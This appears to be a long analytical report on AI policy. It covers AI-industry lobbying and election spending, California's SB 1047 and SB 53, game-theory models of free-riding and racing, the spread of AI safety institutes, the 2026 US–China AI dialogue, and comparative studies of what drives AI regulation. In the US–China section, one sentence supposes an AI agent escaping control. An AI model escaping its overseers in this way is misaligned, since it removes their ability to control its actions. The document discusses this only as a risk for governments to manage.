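AI companies try to shape American policy by lobbying officials, testifying to legislators and influencing elections. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Company executives also often testify at congressional hearings. They understand the systems better than most legislators do, but they have an interest in the outcome, and their advice can change. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

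Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect members of Congress who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million early in the year. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an opposing network that supports candidates who want safety rules.

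The two sides raised similar amounts, although Olson's argument might lead one to expect the industry to outspend its opponents many times over. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the Public First network's main organisation claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June. The tracking project Citation Needed puts the total for Leading the Future and its affiliated committees at $80.8 million, of which they had spent $37.3 million. That total excludes an affiliated non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. Public First's money does not show that the general public has organised, since about a quarter of it came from one AI company. The contest is better described as one between two small groups with strong interests or convictions.

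The primary results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, one lost and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. The two groups had opposite aims, yet both won more than 90% of the time, so they were probably choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The one race that clearly set them against each other was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety, lost. Leading the Future won that contest, but the field was crowded and one race is not enough to show that its spending decided the result.

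Unspent money can also influence politicians. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two dormant committees through which Meta had set aside $65 million, including $20 million for California. A legislator who knows about such a fund may drop a bill to avoid having the money used against them. Studies that count only advertisements will miss this effect.

The cryptocurrency industry offers a precedent. Its main super PAC spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, supporting candidates from both parties. In July 2025, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. President Trump also supported the law, so the spending may not have been decisive.

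AI companies have been less successful in Congress so far. Leading the Future wants a "national regulatory framework", which the news site NOTUS calls a euphemism for preventing states from enforcing their own AI laws. Attempts to limit state laws failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, and the Senate rejected one of them 99 to 1. Most of the election spending came later, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test of its effect.

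### California's AI laws

California is home to most of the leading American developers, and its legislature has tried several ways of regulating them. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

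OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on the cost of training would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach.

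A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it drops SB 1047's liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

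In 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which returned to independent checks. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and it would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors for misconduct. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, well before the Hugging Face intrusion.

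The industry opposed the stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed. It put up less resistance to a lighter bill, which became law. This pattern is consistent with industry opposition having an effect, but Newsom also had his own reasons, and his experts had recommended greater transparency. Opinion was also changing between the two bills, so comparing them cannot show how much of SB 1047 would have survived without the lobbying.

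### Why developers support some rules

AI companies that support regulation may be sincerely worried about what they are building. Anthropic's $20 million donation is fairly good evidence of this, because it supported candidates who might impose costs on the company. Public statements of concern are weaker evidence because they cost much less. Companies can also have a commercial reason to fear an accident, since one developer's disaster could lead to harsh rules for the whole industry.

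The other reading is that companies support light rules to avoid heavier ones or to burden their competitors. Just Security argues that large companies want regulation at least partly because friendly rules would strengthen their position and raise costs for others. SB 53 fits this reading quite well. Sixteen AI companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring the same thing would cost them little and would stop a rival from saving money by skipping the work. DuPont made a similar calculation earlier, when it supported an international limit on CFCs while expecting stricter American rules.

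Both motives can exist in the same company, and even in the same person. A company's response to rules that would require it to do something new and expensive can help show which motive is stronger. A company that is mainly worried about risk should support at least some of these rules, while one that mainly wants light regulation will support rules that match what it already does and oppose the rest. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is ambiguous by this test, because it accepted a bill stricter than existing practice only after legislators had weakened it.

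A company's motive for supporting a rule matters less to a legislature than whether the rule works. Good rules can pass with the support of companies that want them for selfish reasons. But that support is likely to disappear when a stricter rule is needed, so past endorsements are a poor guide to what the industry will accept after a serious accident.

Some governments can overrule companies more easily than others. According to Just Security, only China has succeeded in breaking up its technology companies, in a campaign between 2020 and 2023 that greatly reduced their market value. But even a government that can overrule its companies may refuse to restrict AI if it fears that a rival state will gain an advantage.

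### Free-riding and races

Two problems can stop governments from taking precautions together. In the first, each government would like others to bear the cost. Suppose a precaution is worth 4 to each of two countries, A and B, and costs 6 to whichever country takes it. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's gain or loss and the second is B's.

| Free-riding | B takes the precaution | B does nothing |
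|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it does nothing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore do nothing and end up with 0, although each could have had 2 if both had acted. Research on AI safety fits this table, because a country can use another's published findings without paying for them.

In a race to develop AI, delaying a powerful system until it has been properly tested risks giving a rival an advantage.

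| Race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −1, −1 |

In a race, as with free-riding, each country does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The two situations differ in what happens to a country that cooperates alone. With free-riding, it loses 2, the part of its cost that it does not get back, and the other country's inaction does it no further harm. A rich government may accept that loss, as the United States did when it paid for asteroid searches. In a race, a country that holds back alone loses 4 because its rival gets ahead. Sharing costs can solve the free-riding problem, but solving the race problem requires each side to be confident that the other is also holding back.

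That confidence is worth nothing in the table above, because racing pays even against a rival that is certain to hold back. But suppose the winner of the race would still suffer if its untested system went wrong, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, since 3 is more than 2, while racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A should hold back when

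3p − 4(1 − p) > 2p − (1 − p)

which is true when p is greater than 0.75. If falling behind cost A only 2 instead of 4, a probability above 0.5 would be enough. Inspections could therefore make a great difference to governments that fear losing control of AI, and none to governments that think of it only as a prize. The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides' beliefs about the danger matter as much as their trust in each other.

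Many officials describe AI as a race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A large lead could also let the leader slow down to take precautions without falling behind, but it gives the other side more reason to hurry. Just Security describes the result as a tragedy in which those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

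### Copying and pressure between governments

Governments often follow each other even without a treaty. In *Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions* (2020), Sebhatu and colleagues studied when OECD members adopted measures such as school closures and bans on public events. Most did so within a few weeks in March 2020, although they differed greatly in population, hospital capacity and number of infections. The number of other countries that had already adopted a measure predicted a government's decision much better than the state of its own epidemic. More democratic governments were slower to act but more strongly influenced by other countries' decisions.

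Governments responding to the same news may look as if they are copying each other. In March 2020 they all saw the pictures from Italian hospitals, and on 11 March the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic. Statistical adjustments cannot fully separate a shared reaction to such news from imitation. Still, countries with few cases acted at almost the same time as countries with many, which is hard to explain unless they were paying attention to each other. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that some governments may have locked down too early or too late because they followed others instead of considering their own situation.

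Governments can also pressure each other directly. In *The politics of pledges*, Park (2024) examined how Australia and Canada set their climate targets before the 2021 Glasgow summit, using 76 interviews with officials, politicians, journalists, campaigners and business representatives. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had already strengthened their pledges and were urging others to do the same.

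Canada's government under Justin Trudeau wanted to lead on climate and would have raised its 2030 target anyway, but Park found that pressure from its peers led it to choose the most ambitious target it considered possible, a cut of 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels instead of 30 per cent. In Australia, Scott Morrison's government refused to strengthen its 2030 target, but shortly before the summit it promised net-zero emissions by 2050. Long-term targets are often easy to promise, but this one caused Morrison trouble at home because the National Party, his coalition partner, opposed it.

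The interviews make it plausible that peer pressure changed both decisions. But participants may exaggerate the importance of diplomacy they took part in, and two wealthy US allies are not typical countries. Park found that the effect depended on a country's economic and strategic ties with its peers and on the expected domestic consequences of giving in or refusing. Pressure had the least effect on Australia's nearer-term target, which Morrison's own government would have had to start meeting.

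For AI, the same ties may discourage regulation. In 2021 the United States was urging its allies to do more about climate change. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, its vice president warned them against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported. If Park is right about peer pressure, allies that depend on American trade and protection now have a reason to regulate AI less.

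### The spread of AI safety institutes

The clearest case of governments copying each other on AI is the spread of safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco, although not every member had an institute yet. India announced one in January 2025, and a group of Chinese research organisations presented a counterpart the next month.

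Governments gave their institutes similar names and tasks, which a shared concern about AI would not explain on its own, since they could have responded with a licensing authority, a research fund or nothing at all. The summits gave them a model to copy and a deadline for announcements. Some governments might have set up institutes even without an example, because ChatGPT was news everywhere.

Institutes were also easy to copy because they avoid both problems in the tables. They cost little, so a country gains little by leaving the work to others, and they do not slow its developers, so rivals gain no advantage. Companies also have little reason to lobby against them, particularly where testing is voluntary. None of this applies to a rule that delays the release of a model, so the spread of institutes does not show that binding rules would spread similarly.

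Copied institutions may also change their purpose, which a count of institutes would not show. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American commerce secretary presented the new name as a move away from using safety to justify regulation.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

The race matters most for the United States and China. They held their first dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are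 nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But unlike the 2024 understanding, which the White House put in writing, the new one appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military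 SI*).

Trump has sent conflicting signals about AI rules. He said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. He faces little pressure from the American public to accept international rules.

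The competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Mint reports that the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, helped write the rule. China objected, and on 4 December its foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, which may give American developers more time to be careful. They also encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, as Alibaba is already doing, and each company that switches reduces US leverage.

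Talks and export controls are compatible because an incident channel does not require either side to slow down. Both governments would lose if one mistook an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, so even rivals have a reason to warn each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggests that the modest results in September may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. He notes that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint harder for both.

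The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government seems to have published any results by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would be a much larger step, because they could delay releases in both countries.

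Even the incident channel was largely unimplemented in mid-November. The two governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify an alert. The US government's October reporting directive names no penalties, so what the government can tell China still depends largely on what AI companies choose to report.

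## Which governments have acted on AI

Most research on AI policy describes one government at a time. Few studies compare governments and test several possible drivers together, and the most detailed of these covers US states rather than countries.

### AI bills in American states

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 AI bills that state legislators introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. The bills came from a tracker run by the think tank Brookings, and every state had at least one. States are easier to compare than countries because they share a constitution, a national government and much of their news. But the comparison cannot test drivers that hardly differ between states, such as press freedom or military rivalry.

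Their qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) used five conditions: the age of the population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and the party that voters lean towards. They also sorted the bills into three themes. Protection bills deal with harm to individuals, such as harm from automated decisions about health care. Transparency bills cover deepfakes, chatbots and the origin of online content. Governance bills set up institutions and rules for overseeing AI.

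| Theme | Combinations with many bills | Combinations with few bills |
|---|---|---|
| All bills | Democratic-leaning and young; or rich with a Democratic governor | Republican-leaning; or old and poor; or old with a Republican governor |
| Protection | Democratic-leaning and rich, with high poverty | Republican-leaning; or Republican governor; or poor with high poverty |
| Transparency | Democratic-leaning with a Republican governor, and either low income or high poverty | Republican-leaning; or poor with a Democratic governor; or rich with low poverty and a Republican governor |
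| Governance | Rich with high poverty; or rich with a Democratic governor | Republican-leaning; or old with low income, high poverty or a Republican governor |

Six states, including California, New York and Illinois, fit both of the combinations associated with many bills overall. Denford and colleagues conclude that AI legislation requires both capacity and political will. Some states lack the money and expertise to act, and others have them but oppose regulation.

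The evidence for political will is stronger. A Republican-leaning electorate predicted few bills of every kind on its own, while low income mattered only in combination with another factor. Nevada had many bills without high income because its population is young and leans Democratic. Its case supports the study's conclusion only if a young population counts as capacity, which is a stretch. Elsewhere, the study makes a different claim, that states legislate when either capacity or motivation is strong enough.

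Income is also an indirect measure of a legislature's capacity. New York's legislators introduce well over 10,000 bills on all subjects in a two-year session, while those in Texas normally meet for only 140 days every two years. The study describes no adjustment for such differences, so some states may have many AI bills only because their legislatures introduce many bills of every kind.

The study reports how much of the outcome each combination covers, but not how consistently the combination leads to it. For example, if eight of the ten states that introduced many bills are rich, high income has a coverage of 80 per cent. But if twelve other rich states introduced few bills, its consistency is only 40 per cent (8 of 20), and high income would be a poor predictor of whether a state introduces many bills. The study also classifies Virginia inconsistently, listing it under a Republican governor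 for transparency bills and a Democratic one for governance bills, although a Republican held the office throughout.

### High income with high poverty

Protection bills were common only in rich, Democratic-leaning states with high poverty, most clearly California and New York. Denford and colleagues call this combination of high income and high poverty "high income inequality". If that description is right, the finding would be rare evidence about inequality and AI policy.

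However, average income and the poverty rate do not determine inequality. Suppose five people in one state earn 10, 40, 50, 60 and 90 thousand dollars, and five in another earn 10, 30, 30, 30 and 150 thousand. Both states have an average income of 50 thousand dollars and one poor person in five, but their Gini coefficients are 0.29 and 0.45. The coefficients differ because income is spread differently among the people who are not poor, which the poverty rate does not measure.

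The label fits New York, which has one of the highest Gini coefficients of any state. But it would leave out Connecticut, which is nearly as unequal and has less poverty than the country as a whole, and Louisiana, which is very unequal but has a low average income.

Poverty does not seem to create demand for protection on its own either, since poor states with high poverty rates introduced few protection bills. California and New York also share large populations, big media and technology industries, and many campaign groups, any of which could explain their bills equally well. The finding therefore provides very little evidence on whether inequality drives AI policy.

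### From bills to laws

A single legislator can introduce a bill that has no prospect of passing. In a follow-up study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) checked what had happened to 386 bills by 20 October 2025. By then, 44 of the 114 governance bills (39 per cent) had passed, compared with 15.5 per cent of transparency bills and an even smaller share of protection bills. The researchers suspect that governance bills met little resistance because they mostly concern how government runs its own operations.

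Some conditions that produced bills were also associated with bills failing to become law. Bills tended not to pass in high-income states with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and richer states had a higher rate of failed bills. Denford and colleagues speculate that technology companies in these states persuade legislators to stall. Busy legislatures may also produce more duplicates. If both chambers introduce the same bill and only one version passes, the other counts as a failure. Many bills in the "not passed" group were still active, so their outcome was unknown.

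States with a stronger business environment had fewer failed bills, which the researchers attribute to companies helping to improve the drafts. Companies may also have weakened the bills, and a count of laws cannot show whether they improved or weakened them.

Counting bills also overlooks states that introduce few bills but still pass AI laws. Utah and Texas, both controlled by Republicans, have each passed one. Utah's 2024 law requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, and Texas passed a broader law in 2025. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, and 31 states have assigned a committee to study AI. Nobody has tested whether party, income, age and poverty predict how strict those laws are.

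### Frontier AI readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries' preparation for risks from the most capable AI. Its team answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. It used the answers to rate each country on a five-tier scale for 22 indicators in six dimensions. A rating in the top two tiers means the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

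| Dimension | Share of ratings in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. This resembles climate policy, where many governments set targets and far fewer carry them out.

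The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who works at Renmin University and an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Chinese institutions wrote the text, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. China is also one of the countries assessed, which is a reason for caution, but others can check the ratings because the team published its criteria. The team gives no country an overall score and warns against reading the results as a ranking.

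Other reasons also justify that warning. The team chose countries partly because they publish enough information, and a "no" means only that the team found no evidence. A secretive government will therefore look less prepared than an open one with the same arrangements. Countries with a free press tend to have more open governments, so the ratings could correlate with press freedom even if journalists had no influence on AI policy.

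High-income countries were better prepared overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were about equally prepared, so readiness did not rise steadily with income. But three countries are too few to represent the poorer half of the world. The assessment also leaves out military AI, where rivalry between states probably matters most.

### What a sample of 24 can show

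A researcher could still add up the ratings and correlate them with press freedom, inequality or another driver. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation between two variables must be at least

r = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of countries and t is a threshold that depends on n. With 24 countries, t is 2.07, so r = 2.07 ÷ √(2.07² + 22), or about 0.40.

Few drivers are likely to correlate so strongly with policy. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 24 countries would miss it about 70 per cent of the time. A study would need about 85 countries for the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.69.

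Adjusting for other factors makes this worse. In the invented example of press freedom and national income, adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.5 to 0.22, about half of what a study of 24 countries would need. Testing many drivers, on the other hand, can produce false positives. If a researcher tested seven drivers against each of the six dimensions, about two of the 42 results would look significant by chance even if no driver had any effect. The countries are also not fully independent, because the assessment counts the European Union's AI rules separately for France, Germany and Italy.

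Larger comparisons exist. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) lists the main ones, including an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights covering 188 countries and one by the International Monetary Fund covering 174. They mostly assess how well a country could use AI and benefit from it, so a high score doesn't show that the country has regulated AI.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) used the Oxford Insights scores to compare coordinated market economies, such as Germany, with liberal ones, such as the United States. Companies, banks and unions negotiate more with each other in coordinated economies. These economies scored about 5 points higher after adjustments for population, income and urbanisation, but the margin of error ran from roughly 2 points lower to 12 points higher. Finnegan linked a similar kind of bargaining to stricter climate policy. The scores cannot show whether such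 bargaining has the same effect on AI policy, because the estimate is imprecise and the scores measure readiness to use AI rather than AI policy.

Adding more countries to a comparison will not help if the scores are unreliable. Rost used language models to score 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and people then reviewed the results. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 out of 100 across runs. Random error of this size makes it harder to detect a relationship between the scores and any driver.

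### Centralised and decentralised AI policy

*Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examines why some governments keep authority over AI in central agencies while others share it with local governments, companies and researchers. It applies qualitative comparative analysis to the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia, with income per person, AI research and development capacity, and ethical risk as the possible explanations.

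Countries with high income and strong research capacity, such as the United States, China and Germany, tended to take a decentralised approach. Countries with weak research capacity tended to take a centralised approach if they also had high income, as in Russia and Brazil, or high ethical risk, as in India. Sun and Chen conclude that governments care more about developing AI than about managing its risks.

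The study classifies China as the most decentralised of the eight because its measure of decentralisation includes the number of local AI policies, open AI models and developer communities, and China has many of all three. This does not mean that China's central government has given up control. The measure also overlaps with research capacity, since a country with a large AI industry will publish more open models as well as more papers and patents. Part of the main finding may therefore come from measuring the same thing twice.

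The limited role of ethical risk is uncertain too. When Sun and Chen applied a stricter consistency threshold, the route to a decentralised approach required high ethical risk as well as high income and strong research. This is because Germany and Singapore both have high income, strong research and low ethical risk, but only Germany's approach is decentralised. With eight countries, one exception can change the conclusion. The measure of ethical risk uses government-reported incidents and inequality in internet access, so it has little to do with catastrophes.

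The study also explains who makes AI policy rather than how much they make. A decentralised system can have strict rules or hardly any. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes the related point that a country's AI capability affects what its government can inspect and regulate but does not determine how good its regulation is.

### African governments' priorities

Much of the research leaves out countries without a frontier developer. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union, and rated how much each emphasised development and safety.

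All fourteen strategies gave development a high priority. Attention to safety varied much more. It was high in Nigeria and Morocco but low in six countries, including Egypt, Senegal and Zambia. When governments discussed safety, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power or highly capable systems that pursue harmful goals.

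One explanation is that poor governments attend to AI safety only after health, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but point out that disinformation and surveillance already harm people in Africa. Their ratings also give reason to doubt the explanation, because Ethiopia and Rwanda give safety more attention in their strategies than Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, which are richer.

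They also suggest that governments find near-term harms easier to deal with because these have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. This agrees with evidence that concrete harms attract more news coverage and public attention than distant dangers. Limited influence may also lead governments to focus on near-term harms. A government that cannot inspect a frontier developer has little to gain from writing detailed rules for it. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

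Governments' AI strategies are a weak guide to what they do. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its leaders' public statements received a low one. Its prime minister has said "our slumber worries me more than AI". The ratings depend on the judgement of two readers, who do not report how often they agreed. The study also covered only African governments, so it cannot show that income or region explains the pattern. European and American leaders often put development first too.

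### Three kinds of commitment

Governments make AI commitments for at least three purposes: to promote the technology, limit everyday harms and address catastrophic risk. Research that counts all these commitments together can be misleading.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Promote AI | National strategies in Africa; Japan's law on AI research and use |
| Limit everyday harms | China's labelling rules for AI-generated content; the EU's duties for high-risk uses; most American state bills |
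| Address catastrophic risk | Biden's requirement to report safety tests; the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models; California's SB 53 |

A driver may increase one kind of commitment and reduce another. Suppose fear of a rival leads a government to adopt three subsidies for AI companies and drop three planned safety rules. It would have as many AI policies as it would have had without the rivalry, so a researcher who counted them would conclude that rivalry had no effect. A count could also hide industry influence, since companies welcome public investment but often oppose liability.

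Existing counts rarely make this distinction. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) found that AI policy initiatives had increased rapidly, especially in the previous three years, and that most were in high-income countries. These findings show where governments are active, but not whether they are restraining AI or funding its development. The Brookings themes are more specific, but a law on catastrophic risk still counts the same as a bill on deepfakes.

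Governments have passed many laws in response to everyday harms from AI, but enforcement is often weak. Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* finds that, across 135 countries, laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them. A sample of that size could detect a correlation as small as about 0.17, so it is more promising for research on drivers than the 24-country assessment. But the report's index concentrates on human rights, so it could reveal little about why governments prepare for a catastrophe.

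Binding commitments on catastrophic risk are the rarest. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored laws, declarations and company policies on how well they covered different AI risks, where a 3 meant the coverage included enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Companies' voluntary policies covered frontier risks most strongly. These scores are one informal assessment, but they fit the 24-country results, in which few governments could control how companies deploy a model.

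### Commitments that governments reversed

Studies that count policies on a single date can miss reversals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more feasible and cites the American executive order of October 2023, the Bletchley Declaration and the network of safety institutes as signs of growing concern. But President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule to make safety test reporting routine.

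Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) describes the opposite trend. It argues that declarations became broader and commitments weaker between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, because insecure states will not accept binding rules. The United States did not sign the Paris summit's declaration, but China did, so the paper is only half right that the two most capable states walked away from that summit. Rivalry with China may have influenced the American decision, but it does not easily explain why China accepted the text.

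The European Union postponed some of its commitments on AI but did not abandon them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that some duties for high-risk uses of AI would begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and others in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The change took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the first original deadline.

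The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the law were not ready. More than forty European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. Limited capacity and industry pressure both favoured a delay, so it is unclear from the outcome which mattered more. The legislation that made the delay also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so the Union strengthened one protection against everyday harm while weakening another. The Union's duties for general-purpose models, including the rules on the most severe risks, had already begun to apply.

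American states have also retreated. In 2025 Colorado postponed its law on discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that, according to Denford and colleagues, directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI and allows the government to withhold infrastructure funds from states that do not comply. A president cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding might discourage legislators from passing one.

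A commitment's legal form may affect how long it lasts. Trump could revoke an executive order with a signature, but the European Union had to pass new legislation to change its dates. This is a plausible reason to prefer laws to executive orders, though the Colorado case shows that a legislature can also change a law before it takes effect.

### Which drivers researchers have tested on AI

Comparative research on AI policy has tested party control and income most directly. The evidence on most other drivers concerns public attitudes, a few cases or a different outcome.

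| Driver | Comparative test on AI policy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | None | Open governments also score higher because they publish more |
| Public salience | None | Surveys measure what people want, not what governments do |
| Triggering events | None; only case studies of the 2026 incidents | Too few cases and too little time |
| Party control | Bills in 50 states | Measures bills and their progress, not the strictness of laws |
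| Democracy | None; one study of public acceptance of AI | Acceptance is not policy |
| State capacity | Income and education in 50 states; income groups in 24 countries | Income is an indirect measure of capacity |
| Inequality | None; only high income with high poverty in the states | Does not measure inequality |
| Industry interests | Business environment in 50 states | Does not measure lobbying |
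| Rivalry between states | None | Only a few states compete at the frontier |

None of these tests separates cause from correlation. Following the same states over time would help, and Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis with the results of the 2026 sessions. Virginia could be particularly informative because its governor's party changed while its income, age and poverty hardly did. A Republican governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, and a Democrat replaced him in January 2026. If the governor's party matters as much as the first study suggests, similar bills should now have a better chance of becoming law there.
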